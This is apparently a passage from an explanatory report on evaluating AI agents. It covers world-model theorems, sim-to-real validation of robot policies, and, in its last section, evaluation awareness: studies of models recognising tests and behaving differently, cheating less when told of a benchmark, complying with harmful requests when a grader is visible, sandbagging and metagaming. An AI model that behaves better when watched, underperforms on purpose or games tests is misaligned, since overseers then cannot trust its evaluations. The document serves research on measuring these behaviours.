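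*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two ways of succeeding always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, even though nothing can be learned from its choices.

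Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that choose predictably. The tester can let the agent aim for either one pull of B that leaves the door shut or several openings in a row. A perfect agent prefers seven openings to one failure, but one failure to eight openings. Those two choices place the probability that pulling B opens the door between 0.797 and 0.812.

The extension to hidden states is less useful for inference-based agents than it sounds. Cifuentes defines goals in terms of the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying environment. The proof also relies on an agent that moves mostly at random and has unlimited time, so the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for slowness.

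The theorem also does not show that an agent plans. It proves that the model is present in the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues say that this does not establish what the agent uses it for. A table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. The number of possible goals grows so fast with their length that such a table soon becomes impossibly large, but the recovery procedure needs only a small set of goals, which an agent could have memorised. A tester who wants evidence against memorisation should therefore draw goals at random from a much larger set.

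The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. An agent that only has to reach a goal with its next action can act perfectly without its choices revealing any transition probability. For example, if no other lever works more often than B, an agent that always pulls B has the best possible chance of opening the door on the next pull, whether B works 80% of the time or 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover these probabilities from such an agent's choices, so a perfect score on one-step tasks is no evidence that the agent has a world model.

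## Making tests more realistic and checking that they predict real performance

An agent that passes every test in the lever room may still fail in a real building, where camera readings can be wrong, rules change, and the agent's hypotheses may all be false. It is more useful to treat realism as a list of separate complications than as a single scale from "simple" to "realistic", because each complication tests a different part of the agent.

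| Part of realism | A version for the lever room | What it strains most |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | A camera image instead of the word "open" | Perception |
| Noise | One report in five is wrong | Belief updating |
| Hidden state | The latch jams after an unknown number of pulls | Memory |
| Changing rules | The controlling lever sometimes changes | The prediction step |
| Other agents | A second robot also pulls levers | The world model |
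| Long horizons | Twenty locked rooms in a row | Rollouts and memory |
| Costly mistakes | Lever D sets off an alarm that costs 100 points | The decision to stop exploring |
| Misspecification | Two levers must be pulled together | The hypothesis space |

The amount of each complication also matters. For example, an agent that gets through one room 95% of the time gets through twenty in a row only 36% of the time.

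### Adding one complication at a time

The easiest way to make a test more realistic is to start from a unit-level test that the agent has passed, add one complication, and run it again. If the score falls, the tester knows that the complication caused it. Complications can interact, as the aids in Alchemy did, so the tester should also run the test with all of them together, and then with each one removed in turn. For eight complications, this makes 18 conditions, including the original test.

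The tester has to recompute the correct answer after adding each complication, because a complication can make the task harder for any agent. After "A: shut" and "B: open", the correct probability that B is the controlling lever was 0.783. If one report in five is wrong, the controlling lever produces a report of "open" 68% of the time and any other lever 26% of the time, so the correct probability for B falls to 0.518. An agent that still reports 0.783 is overconfident, even though it passed the original test.

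This method only covers complications that somebody has thought of. A complication can also have no effect in the chosen world. In one case, a missing prediction step made no difference because the controlling lever never changed.

### When every hypothesis is false

Misspecification needs its own test because an agent can update its beliefs perfectly and still become sure of something false. Suppose the agent can now pull one or two levers at once. The door opens with probability 0.8 if the agent pulls B and D together, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The agent still considers only its four original hypotheses. Under each one, the door opens with probability 0.8 whenever the agent pulls one particular lever, alone or with another.

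The agent pulls B and D together three times, and the door opens each time. It then pulls A with B, and B with C, and the door stays shut both times. The first row of the table shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to these five pulls, and the other two rows show what happens as the agent continues.

| Evidence so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five joint pulls | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.952 |
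| Then D alone, shut three times | 0.007 | 0.807 | 0.007 | 0.179 |
| Then B alone, shut three times | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.886 |

After five pulls, the agent is 95% sure that D controls the door. Checking how well this hypothesis fits the evidence can't reveal the mistake yet, because the agent has never pulled D without B, and the false hypothesis predicts the same results as the true one for all five pulls. When the agent pulls D alone and it fails, the agent switches to B, and when B fails, it switches back to D. If an agent's confidence keeps swinging between hypotheses like this, the true one is probably not among those it is considering.

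One way to test whether an agent can notice that no single lever controls the door is to measure its surprise. Before the six solo pulls, the agent's beliefs implied only a 0.6% chance that the door would stay shut on all six. Under a rule that the door opens on 10% of pulls, whichever lever the agent tries, that chance is 53%. To set a threshold for how much surprise counts as a warning, the tester can run many episodes in rooms where a single lever does control the door and choose the level that produces false alarms in 5% of them. The tester then runs the two-lever room and records how often the alarm goes off and after how many pulls.

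With a language model, the tester can offer "none of these" as a fifth answer. Half of the rooms should have a single controlling lever, so that an agent can't get full marks by always answering "none of these".

Chu and colleagues treat revising a model after persistent prediction failures as a separate, higher capability than planning with a fixed model. If the agent added the six possible pairs to its hypothesis space and gave all ten hypotheses equal priors, the same eleven pulls would make it 98% sure of the pair B and D. A tester should score separately whether an agent notices the problem, finds the new hypothesis and acts on it, because the models tested on AutumnBench often noticed a contradiction but kept using the old rule.

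### Measuring whether a test predicts reality

However many complications a test includes, the tester still has to check that its scores say something about real performance. This means running several agents in both the test and reality. Suppose five agents have these success rates:

| Agent | Simulation | Reality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
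| 3 | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| 4 | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. If $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of agents,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

The simulation ranks the five agents correctly except for reversing agents 2 and 3, but it overstates their success rates by 25.6 percentage points on average. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on simulating surgical robots, calls this measure the mean bias error. The simulation can therefore be used to rank agents, but not to confirm that one meets a required success rate. If a user needs an agent that succeeds at least half the time, all five pass in simulation, but two fail in reality.

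The overstatement varies from 18 to 35 points, so subtracting 25.6 points from every score doesn't correct for it. A straight line fitted to the five agents predicts that a new agent with a simulated score of 75% will succeed 48% of the time in reality, but the 95% prediction interval runs from 30% to 65%.

The ranking is also less certain than the 0.9 correlation makes it look. If five agents were ranked at random, the rank correlation would be at least 0.9 about 4% of the time. If each real score comes from 50 trials, its standard error is about 7 points, so the true order of the three best agents is unknown.

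Many robotics papers report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Here it is 0.92. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that this correlation can be unstable when agents have similar real success rates. With only the three best agents, it drops to 0.60. If agent 1 had succeeded 51% of the time and agent 3 54%, changes well within the noise, the correlation for those three would be −0.72.

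Rank correlation has a different weakness, because it treats all swaps of neighbours alike. Suppose the real scores, in the same order, were 55, 52, 35, 50 and 30. The rank correlation would still be 0.9, but a user who trusted the simulation would choose an agent that succeeds 35% of the time over one that succeeds 50% of the time. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to capture this. With $R_i$ as agent $i$'s real score and $S_i$ as its simulated score,

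$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulation puts agents $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The measure therefore takes each agent's worst misranking, judged by the difference in real success, and averages over the agents. It is 0.008 for the original table and 0.06 for the altered scores. A tester should report it along with a correlation and the mean bias error, since a simulation can do well on one and badly on another.

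### Published comparisons with real robots

Robotics has the most data of this kind. SIMPLER (Li, Hsu and colleagues) is a set of physics simulations of real robot workspaces. *WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a video generator as the test environment and compared it with a physics simulator called RoboTwin. *AutoEval* (2025) kept the real robot but automated the human supervisor's work. In all three, the agents were policies that control a robot arm.

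| Test | Agents and tasks | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded data | 6 agents, 3 tasks | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| SIMPLER (physics simulation) | 6 agents, 3 tasks | 0.924 | 0.056 |
| RoboTwin (physics simulation) | 4 agents, 3 tasks | 0.411 | 0.261 |
| WorldEval (learned video) | 4 agents, 3 tasks | 0.942 | 0.044 |
| AutoEval (automated real trials) | 6 agents, 5 tasks | 0.942 | 0.015 |

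Only the first and second rows, and the third and fourth, can be compared directly, because other pairs of rows involve different agents and tasks. The choice of agents strongly affects the correlation. SIMPLER's six agents included a checkpoint from the very beginning of training, which almost any reasonable test would rank near the bottom, and this makes a high correlation easier to get.

### Replaying recorded data

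In a replay test, the tester shows the agent recordings from the real environment and compares its predictions or chosen actions with what happened. The test is very easy to repeat, and the agent can't damage anything. Replay works well for testing perception, belief updating and one-step prediction.

Replay works badly for planning because a recording doesn't change with the agent's actions. If the recording shows someone pulling B and the agent would have pulled C, the tester can't know what C would have done. A replay also returns the agent to the recorded path at every step, whereas in a live run a small mistake puts it in an unfamiliar position, where it may make a larger one. This may be why error on recorded actions predicted real success so poorly in the first row of the table. *AutoEval* found a negative correlation and concluded that this error isn't a reliable guide to real performance.

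### Physics simulators

Li, Hsu and colleagues aimed for a simulation just realistic enough to rank agents correctly, rather than an exact copy of the real workspace, which would have required artists and careful measurements of properties like friction. To match the real arm's movements, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated arm followed the recorded path. To match the workspace's appearance, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm.

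Some inaccuracies mattered much more than others. Badly tuned joints raised MMRV from 0.031 to as much as 0.100 on a task where the robot picks up a can. Changing the can's mass or the gripper's friction moved success rates by up to 15%, but the simulation still ranked the policies well.

Making the simulation look more realistic didn't always help. On a drawer task, MMRV worsened from 0.087 with no visual matching to 0.142 with a real background and a realistic drawer but an unmatched arm, then improved to 0.050 with all three matched. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies between parts of a scene can confuse a policy. They compared only three policies, so a single changed ranking could account for much of the difference. Still, the result is a good reason to check the correlation again after each improvement to a simulator.

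The policies tested in SIMPLER are now more than two years old, and a later re-test was less favourable. *AutoEval* tested six policies, most of them newer, and found that SIMPLER predicted real performance well on some tasks and badly on others. Open-π0, for example, did very poorly at putting a toy eggplant in a sink in simulation but had a high success rate on the real robot. Policies differ in how sensitive they are to a simulation's remaining flaws, so a correlation measured on one group of agents may not hold for the next. Testers should therefore repeat the validation for each new kind of agent.

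A physics simulator takes little compute to run, and SIMPLER ran about seven times as fast as the real robot on one consumer graphics card. Most of the work is in building the simulator. Li, Hsu and colleagues spent the most effort modelling cabinets by hand, and they mainly used rigid objects because cloth and other soft materials are much harder to simulate.

### Learned simulators as test environments

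A learned simulator is a world model used in place of the real environment. The agent sees an image and chooses an action, a video generator predicts the next images, and the agent uses those to choose its next action. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the agent succeeded. Yang argues that when real actions are slow, expensive or dangerous, agents should do most of their training and testing in such simulators, with occasional real trials as a check.

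The same idea applies to software. Yang gives the example of an agent that operates a computer and could do irreversible damage on a user's live account. A language model could stand in for the computer by writing what the screen would show after each command. But the model may accept commands that a real computer would reject, or let a deleted file reappear. The tester can check for these errors by running the same commands on a disposable real machine and comparing the results.

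Li, Zhu and colleagues trained WorldEval's video generator on 1,400 recordings of a two-armed robot and used Gemini 2.0 to judge success. Their average correlation of 0.942 is high, but it comes from only four policies. For a single task with four policies, a correlation that high has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to almost 1. Repeating the comparison on three tasks provides more evidence, but only about those four policies.

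WorldEval's generator receives the policy's internal representation of an action, taken from just before the policy outputs a motor command, rather than the command itself. When Li, Zhu and colleagues tried two other ways of encoding actions, the correlations with real success were −0.862 and −0.333, so whether the test works depends on the encoding. The internal representation might also identify the policy being simulated, which would let the generator reproduce that policy's usual results. A tester could rule this out by evaluating a policy that contributed nothing to the generator's training data.

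In one real trial, a policy suddenly raised both of the robot's arms straight up. The corresponding video broke down into a mosaic, and Li, Zhu and colleagues propose using such breakdowns to detect unsafe actions. One example is weak evidence that this would work. A harmless but unfamiliar action might also break the video, and a simulator that breaks down during an accident can't show how serious the accident would be.

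Learned simulators also tend to make failing agents look better than they are. *ProWorld* (2026) compared generated and real success rates for 12 pairs of policies and tasks and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.95. The fitted line was $y = 0.76x + 18.41$, where $x$ is the real success rate and $y$ the generated one, so a policy with a real success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 26% of the time. Adding recordings of failures to the training data reduced this inflation but did not eliminate it. The line became $y = 0.82x + 10.53$, which would give the same policy a generated success rate of 19%.

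Pooling policies and tasks can also make a simulator look more predictive than it is. If some tasks are much easier than others, a simulator that reproduces only those differences in difficulty will have scores that correlate highly with real scores across all policy-task pairs, even if they don't distinguish good policies from bad ones. The tester should also calculate the correlation within each task.

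Errors accumulate in these simulators as they do in any rollout. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that several general video generators produced plausible short clips, but objects and camera angles became inconsistent within 40 seconds. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) reports that its simulator ranked policies correctly and reproduced the arm's movements well, but had trouble simulating realistic contact between the arm and objects. Since contact often decides whether a task succeeds, testers should check it separately.

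The automatic judge adds errors. Ma and colleagues trained a model to score videos from 0 to 3, and it matched human scores exactly on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. They call this near-perfect agreement, but weighted kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.73, probably because a few scores were very common. A tester should have people check a sample of both the successes and the failures.

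### Why image quality is a poor guide

The learned simulator with the best-looking videos may not be the best choice. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better-looking video helps an agent act. Its world models were part of the agent, not the test environment, but the result is relevant to both uses. The agent proposed several plans, a video generator showed what each would look like, and the agent carried out the best one. The tasks included identifying partly hidden objects, finding the place shown in a photograph, and moving objects with a robot arm, all in conventional simulators.

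Zhang and colleagues compared success on the hidden-object task with the image quality and controllability of the generated video. They scored image quality with models trained to predict human preferences. Controllability is how well the video follows the agent's actions, and they measured it by how closely the generated images resembled what the agent would really have seen. Success rose with controllability, but models that generated high-quality images often helped little.

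The same pattern appeared when the researchers further trained Wan2.1, a large video generator, on examples of actions and the views that followed them. The table shows the agent's success rates.

| World model | Hidden objects | Finding a place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% |
| Wan2.1, original | 58.3% | 38.2% |
| Wan2.1, trained on actions | 62.6% | 45.1% |

The last step in the right-hand column is a difference of only ten episodes out of 144, so the trend across many models is better evidence than any single comparison. The robot arm gained much less. Its best result was 46.5%, compared with 44.5% without a world model, a difference of four episodes in 200.

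The measure of controllability compares images, so a video could score badly for having the wrong lighting even if it followed every action. The safest conclusion is that a video's resemblance to the true outcome of an action predicts success better than how good the video looks. Runway Gen4, a commercial generator controlled only by text, complicates this because it had the highest success rate on hidden objects (64.8%) without any extra training.

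Ma and colleagues seem to contradict *World-in-World*. Across entries to a public competition, measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with a model's quality as a test environment. However, their quality score gives a video with the right outcome 3 points if it looks good and 2 if it looks poor, so some of the correlation follows from the scoring. Correlating visual fidelity with correct outcomes alone would be more informative.

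They found that some visual measures are actively misleading. Background stability, for example, had a correlation of −0.45 with their quality score. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but doesn't respond to anything the agent does. A simple check is to give the simulator two opposite actions from the same starting image and see whether the videos differ in the right way.

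Several recent surveys agree with *World-in-World*. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes visual plausibility as a weak guide to usefulness for control. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes errors of appearance, such as a blurred texture, from errors of dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before it hits the floor. Errors of dynamics are worse for a test because they change the results of the agent's actions, and a viewer may not notice them in an otherwise convincing video.

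### Small real trials

Real-world trials remove the gap between simulation and reality but take a lot of time. Ma and colleagues cite one robotics project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials, or about two and a half minutes per trial. A robot also can't restart from exactly the same position every time, which makes its results harder to repeat.

*AutoEval* automates most of this work. One network judges whether the robot succeeded, and another policy returns the objects to their starting positions. Setting up a new task takes a person one to three hours. A single robot ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours and needed human help only three times. The results closely matched those of trials run by people, as the last row of the earlier table shows.

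The remaining errors were mostly practical. In 50 closely examined episodes, the system recorded three failures as successes. After about eight hours of continuous use, the motors overheated and the success rate fell. A tester who ran one agent in the morning and another in the evening could have mistaken this drop for a difference between the agents. The researchers now let the robot cool for 20 minutes every six hours, and alternating between agents would further reduce this risk.

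Even automated testing yields too few trials to answer some questions. A tester needs about 1,560 trials of each agent, or almost four days on one such robot, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an agent that succeeds 55% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time. Rare accidents are even harder to measure. After 300 independent trials without an accident, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent's accident rate is below 1%.

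### Realistic tests or simple ones

Realistic tests are useful because they measure what users care about. An agent that updates its beliefs perfectly in the lever room can still fail in a real building because none of its hypotheses is true. A test that guarantees that one of them is true can't reveal this weakness. Complications also interact, so an agent that passes a separate test of each one may still fail when they occur together.

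Simple tests are useful because they can show which part of the agent is at fault, and because the tester can repeat the same episode exactly. A half-realistic test may be too complicated to show where the fault is and still predict real performance badly. A capable agent may also notice the test's unrealistic details and behave differently because of them.

The right test depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to repair an agent should start with simple tests and add complications until the fault appears. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs real trials, or a simulator whose absolute scores have proved accurate for similar agents. Someone choosing among many agents only needs a simulator that ranks them correctly.

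Combining the methods makes the best use of a limited number of real trials. Suppose a tester has 20 agents and can run 1,000 real trials. Dividing the trials equally gives each agent 50 and a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the tester first uses a simulation to pick two agents, each gets 500 trials and the standard error falls to about 2 points. But the best agent may have ranked too low in simulation to be picked, as could have happened with Open-π0. The tester should therefore save perhaps 100 of the trials for an agent that ranked low in simulation, preferably one whose design differs from those of the agents used to validate the simulator.

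## Agents that work out they are being tested

An agent that infers how its environment works can also infer what the environment is for. Artificial details are evidence that it is a test. Evaluation awareness is an agent's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested.

Suppose an agent starts out believing that 1% of the situations it meets are tests. It then notices a cue, such as a company whose files all have the same creation date, which appears in 60% of tests and 0.5% of real situations. Bayes' rule gives

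$$P(\text{test} \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.01}{0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.005 \times 0.99} = 0.55$$

One careless detail has raised the agent's probability that it is being tested from 1% to 55%, because the detail is 120 times as likely to appear in a test as outside one. A second, independent detail of the same strength would raise it to 99%. An agent that already expected half of all situations to be tests, as it might after training mostly on exercises, would reach 99% after the first detail.

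An agent's belief that it is being tested can change what it does. Suppose pulling lever D gives the agent information worth 5 points but has a one in ten chance of setting off an alarm, which would lose it 100 points. In a real building, the expected loss is 10 points, so the agent should not pull the lever. But if it is 55% sure that it is in a test where the alarm is harmless, the expected loss falls to 4.5 points and it should pull. The tester would then see a more reckless agent than users normally get. The agent would also take this risk in the 0.5% of real situations where the cue appears by chance.

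### Whether models can tell tests from real use

The most direct measurement is to show a language model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Researchers usually score the answers by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study by Needham and colleagues (2025), who gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked them to judge whether each came from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, where human reviewers were almost perfect at 0.996. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

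*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

They also found two faults in the usual method. Real transcripts tend to come from a mixture of models, so a judge may be responding to a model's writing style rather than signs of a test. When six models judged real coding sessions, they mistook an average of 41% of the Claude Opus 4.5 sessions for tests, compared with 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models. The model in the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. Regenerating the last few replies with the judge's own model did not solve this. Li and colleagues therefore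 recommend comparing tests with real transcripts from the same family of models as the judge.

The other fault is the wording of the question. Some models' AUROC was up to 0.08 lower with a fixed set of questions than with questions chosen for each model on a separate fifth of the data. A tester who used the fixed set could mistake a low score caused by a badly chosen question for a lack of awareness.

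Asking about tests may also make a model suspicious. If this raises its suspicion of every transcript equally, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but it may affect ambiguous transcripts more. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, an assumption that Li and colleagues say nobody has tested.

When tests are rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the conversations it labels as tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9–100% of runs from conventional tests as tests, but also 5.38% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. If 1% of conversations were tests, only 16% of the conversations it labelled as tests would actually be tests. Many of the false alarms came from users who were trying out the model informally or wanted help with schoolwork.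 GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

### How often models mention it unprompted

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. To measure how often it does, testers search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The head of Apollo Research adds in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of the alignment training in that work at least doubled evaluation awareness. Metagaming, which is reasoning about how others will grade or oversee the work, can also arise without alignment training. According to Li and colleagues, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya,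 2026) reports that training for capabilities alone produced it in OpenAI's o3.

Williams and colleagues measured all three signs of awareness in GPT-5.2. The middle column covers two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

| Measure | Alignment tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model mentions an alignment test unprompted | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
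| Metagaming | 61.87–76.03% | 0.12% |

The range in the second row shows how much the rate depends on the scenarios. The rate also depends on what counts as a mention. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reproduces the scale used by Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. A model gets 10 out of 10 if it states without prompting that it is in a safety test and explains how it knows, and at least 7 if it says it is role-playing. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) also counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test". Testers can therefore compare rates only when the scenarios and the rubric are the same.

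Reported awareness of being tested has fallen in one recent model and risen in others. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found spoken awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report published with the model) describes a significantly higher rate than in earlier models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

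If a model mentions being tested less often, that is weak evidence that it has become less aware of tests. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it could often distinguish them from real use without saying so (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*). Li and colleagues note that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time because they have little opportunity to.

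A tester with access to a model's internal activity can look for unspoken awareness of being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, such an analysis suggested that the model privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models. At each model's best layer, the probes separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. As with the board-game probes, this doesn't show that the models use the information.

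### Whether the belief changes behaviour

The best way to find out is to strengthen or weaken an agent's belief that it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, first compared six OpenAI models' test results with similar situations in real coding sessions. In the test, an agent comes across a warning during a long task and succeeds if it respects it.

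Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real situations, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they know they are being watched. They mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. The real situations matched the test only approximately, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

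The models' guesses about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of runs. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its materials, it succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. These figures alone don't show that the guess caused the difference, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the right objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. For an inference-based agent, "this is a test" is therefore better treated as a group of hypotheses, one for each thing the test might measure.

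*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a single sentence had a much larger effect. The task gave the models an easy opportunity to cheat. When the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. This does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the sentence also hints at the objective. The result comes from one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as Fable 5.2's, a tester would need about 30 runs with the sentence and 30 without. For a fall as small as Fable 5.1's, they would need about 2,400 of each.

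Agents can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude Opus that Anthropic deliberately trained on badly designed, automatically graded tasks. The model still refused harmful requests from ordinary users, but agreed to some when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was visible in its environment. It was designed as an extreme case, so it shows that training can produce this behavior, but not how often it does.

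Testers with access to a model's internals can directly weaken its belief that it is being tested. Anthropic suppressed a pattern in Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity that distinguishes testing from conversation. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more, according to the system card, which Igor Ivanov quotes in a shortform post. Suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. The result suggests that ordinary tests made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

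Other evidence supports the objection that awareness often has little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that spoken awareness hardly changed what reasoning models did, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Anthropic found that awareness had only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. The objection seems right for many of the models studied so far, but the difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is a good reason to repeat the check for every new model.

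### Tests of ability and tests of conduct

Awareness matters less when a test measures what an agent can do. An agent trying its hardest to find the right lever should get the same score whether or not it recognises the room as a puzzle. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recognised almost every coding and mathematics test as a test but never mentioned alignment testing in them, and the rate of metagaming was as low as 0.84% in one group. The same lever-room test can also measure whether the agent risks the alarm, which awareness affects a great deal because it is a matter of conduct.

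The main exception is sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers the possibility that a model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce its monitoring. An agent can also score higher if it recognizes a particular benchmark and remembers the answers.

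### Building tests from real usage

Real conversations contain few signs of a test, so one remedy is to build tests from them. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. On all three measures, awareness of being tested was then within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use.

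The tests also predicted misbehaviour after release fairly well. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. However, when Williams and colleagues predicted rates for GPT-5.4, their predictions were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. Their worst prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a fault that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real environments.

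Agents that use tools are harder to test in this way, because an old conversation doesn't contain the response to a new command. Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the missing responses, then showed a judge a real and a simulated session and asked which was real. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, when the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

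That result may not last, because the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against the judge, and a more capable agent may notice what the judge missed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a test even when it is based on real work, and that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

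The conversation up to the cut is a replay, so testers can't tell from it whether the new agent would have gathered good evidence. Real usage also rarely includes the worst situations. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a million simulated ones, so testers still need invented scenarios for rare dangers.

Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat predictions were still accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones.

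### Scoring realism and removing cues

A tester who has to invent a scenario can score its realism before using it, for example with a judge that compares it with real sessions. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute uses logs of its own staff's coding sessions to separate the effect of an artificial task from that of an artificial environment. A tester could test every combination of real and artificial tasks and environments, as with the aids in Alchemy, to check whether awareness of being tested falls only when both are real.

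The next step is to remove cues one at a time and measure awareness again after each change. By the earlier calculation, an agent with a 1% prior stays below a 5% belief that it is being tested only if all the cues together are no more than about five times as likely in a test as in real use. If there is only one cue, and it appears in 0.5% of real situations, it can appear in at most 2.6% of tests. If the tester removes the cue with a ratio of 120 but leaves one with a ratio of 20, the agent's belief that it is being tested still reaches 17%.

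Removing particular phrases to hide that a prompt is a test works best on small models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that these models relied heavily on a few words and on formatting to recognise tests. In an experiment on 200 prompts that had triggered strong awareness, editing those words and adjusting the models' internal activity changed their behaviour in 70.58% of cases. Models with around 12 billion parameters reasoned more about the situation and recognised more benchmarks from memory, and rewording does less to prevent either.

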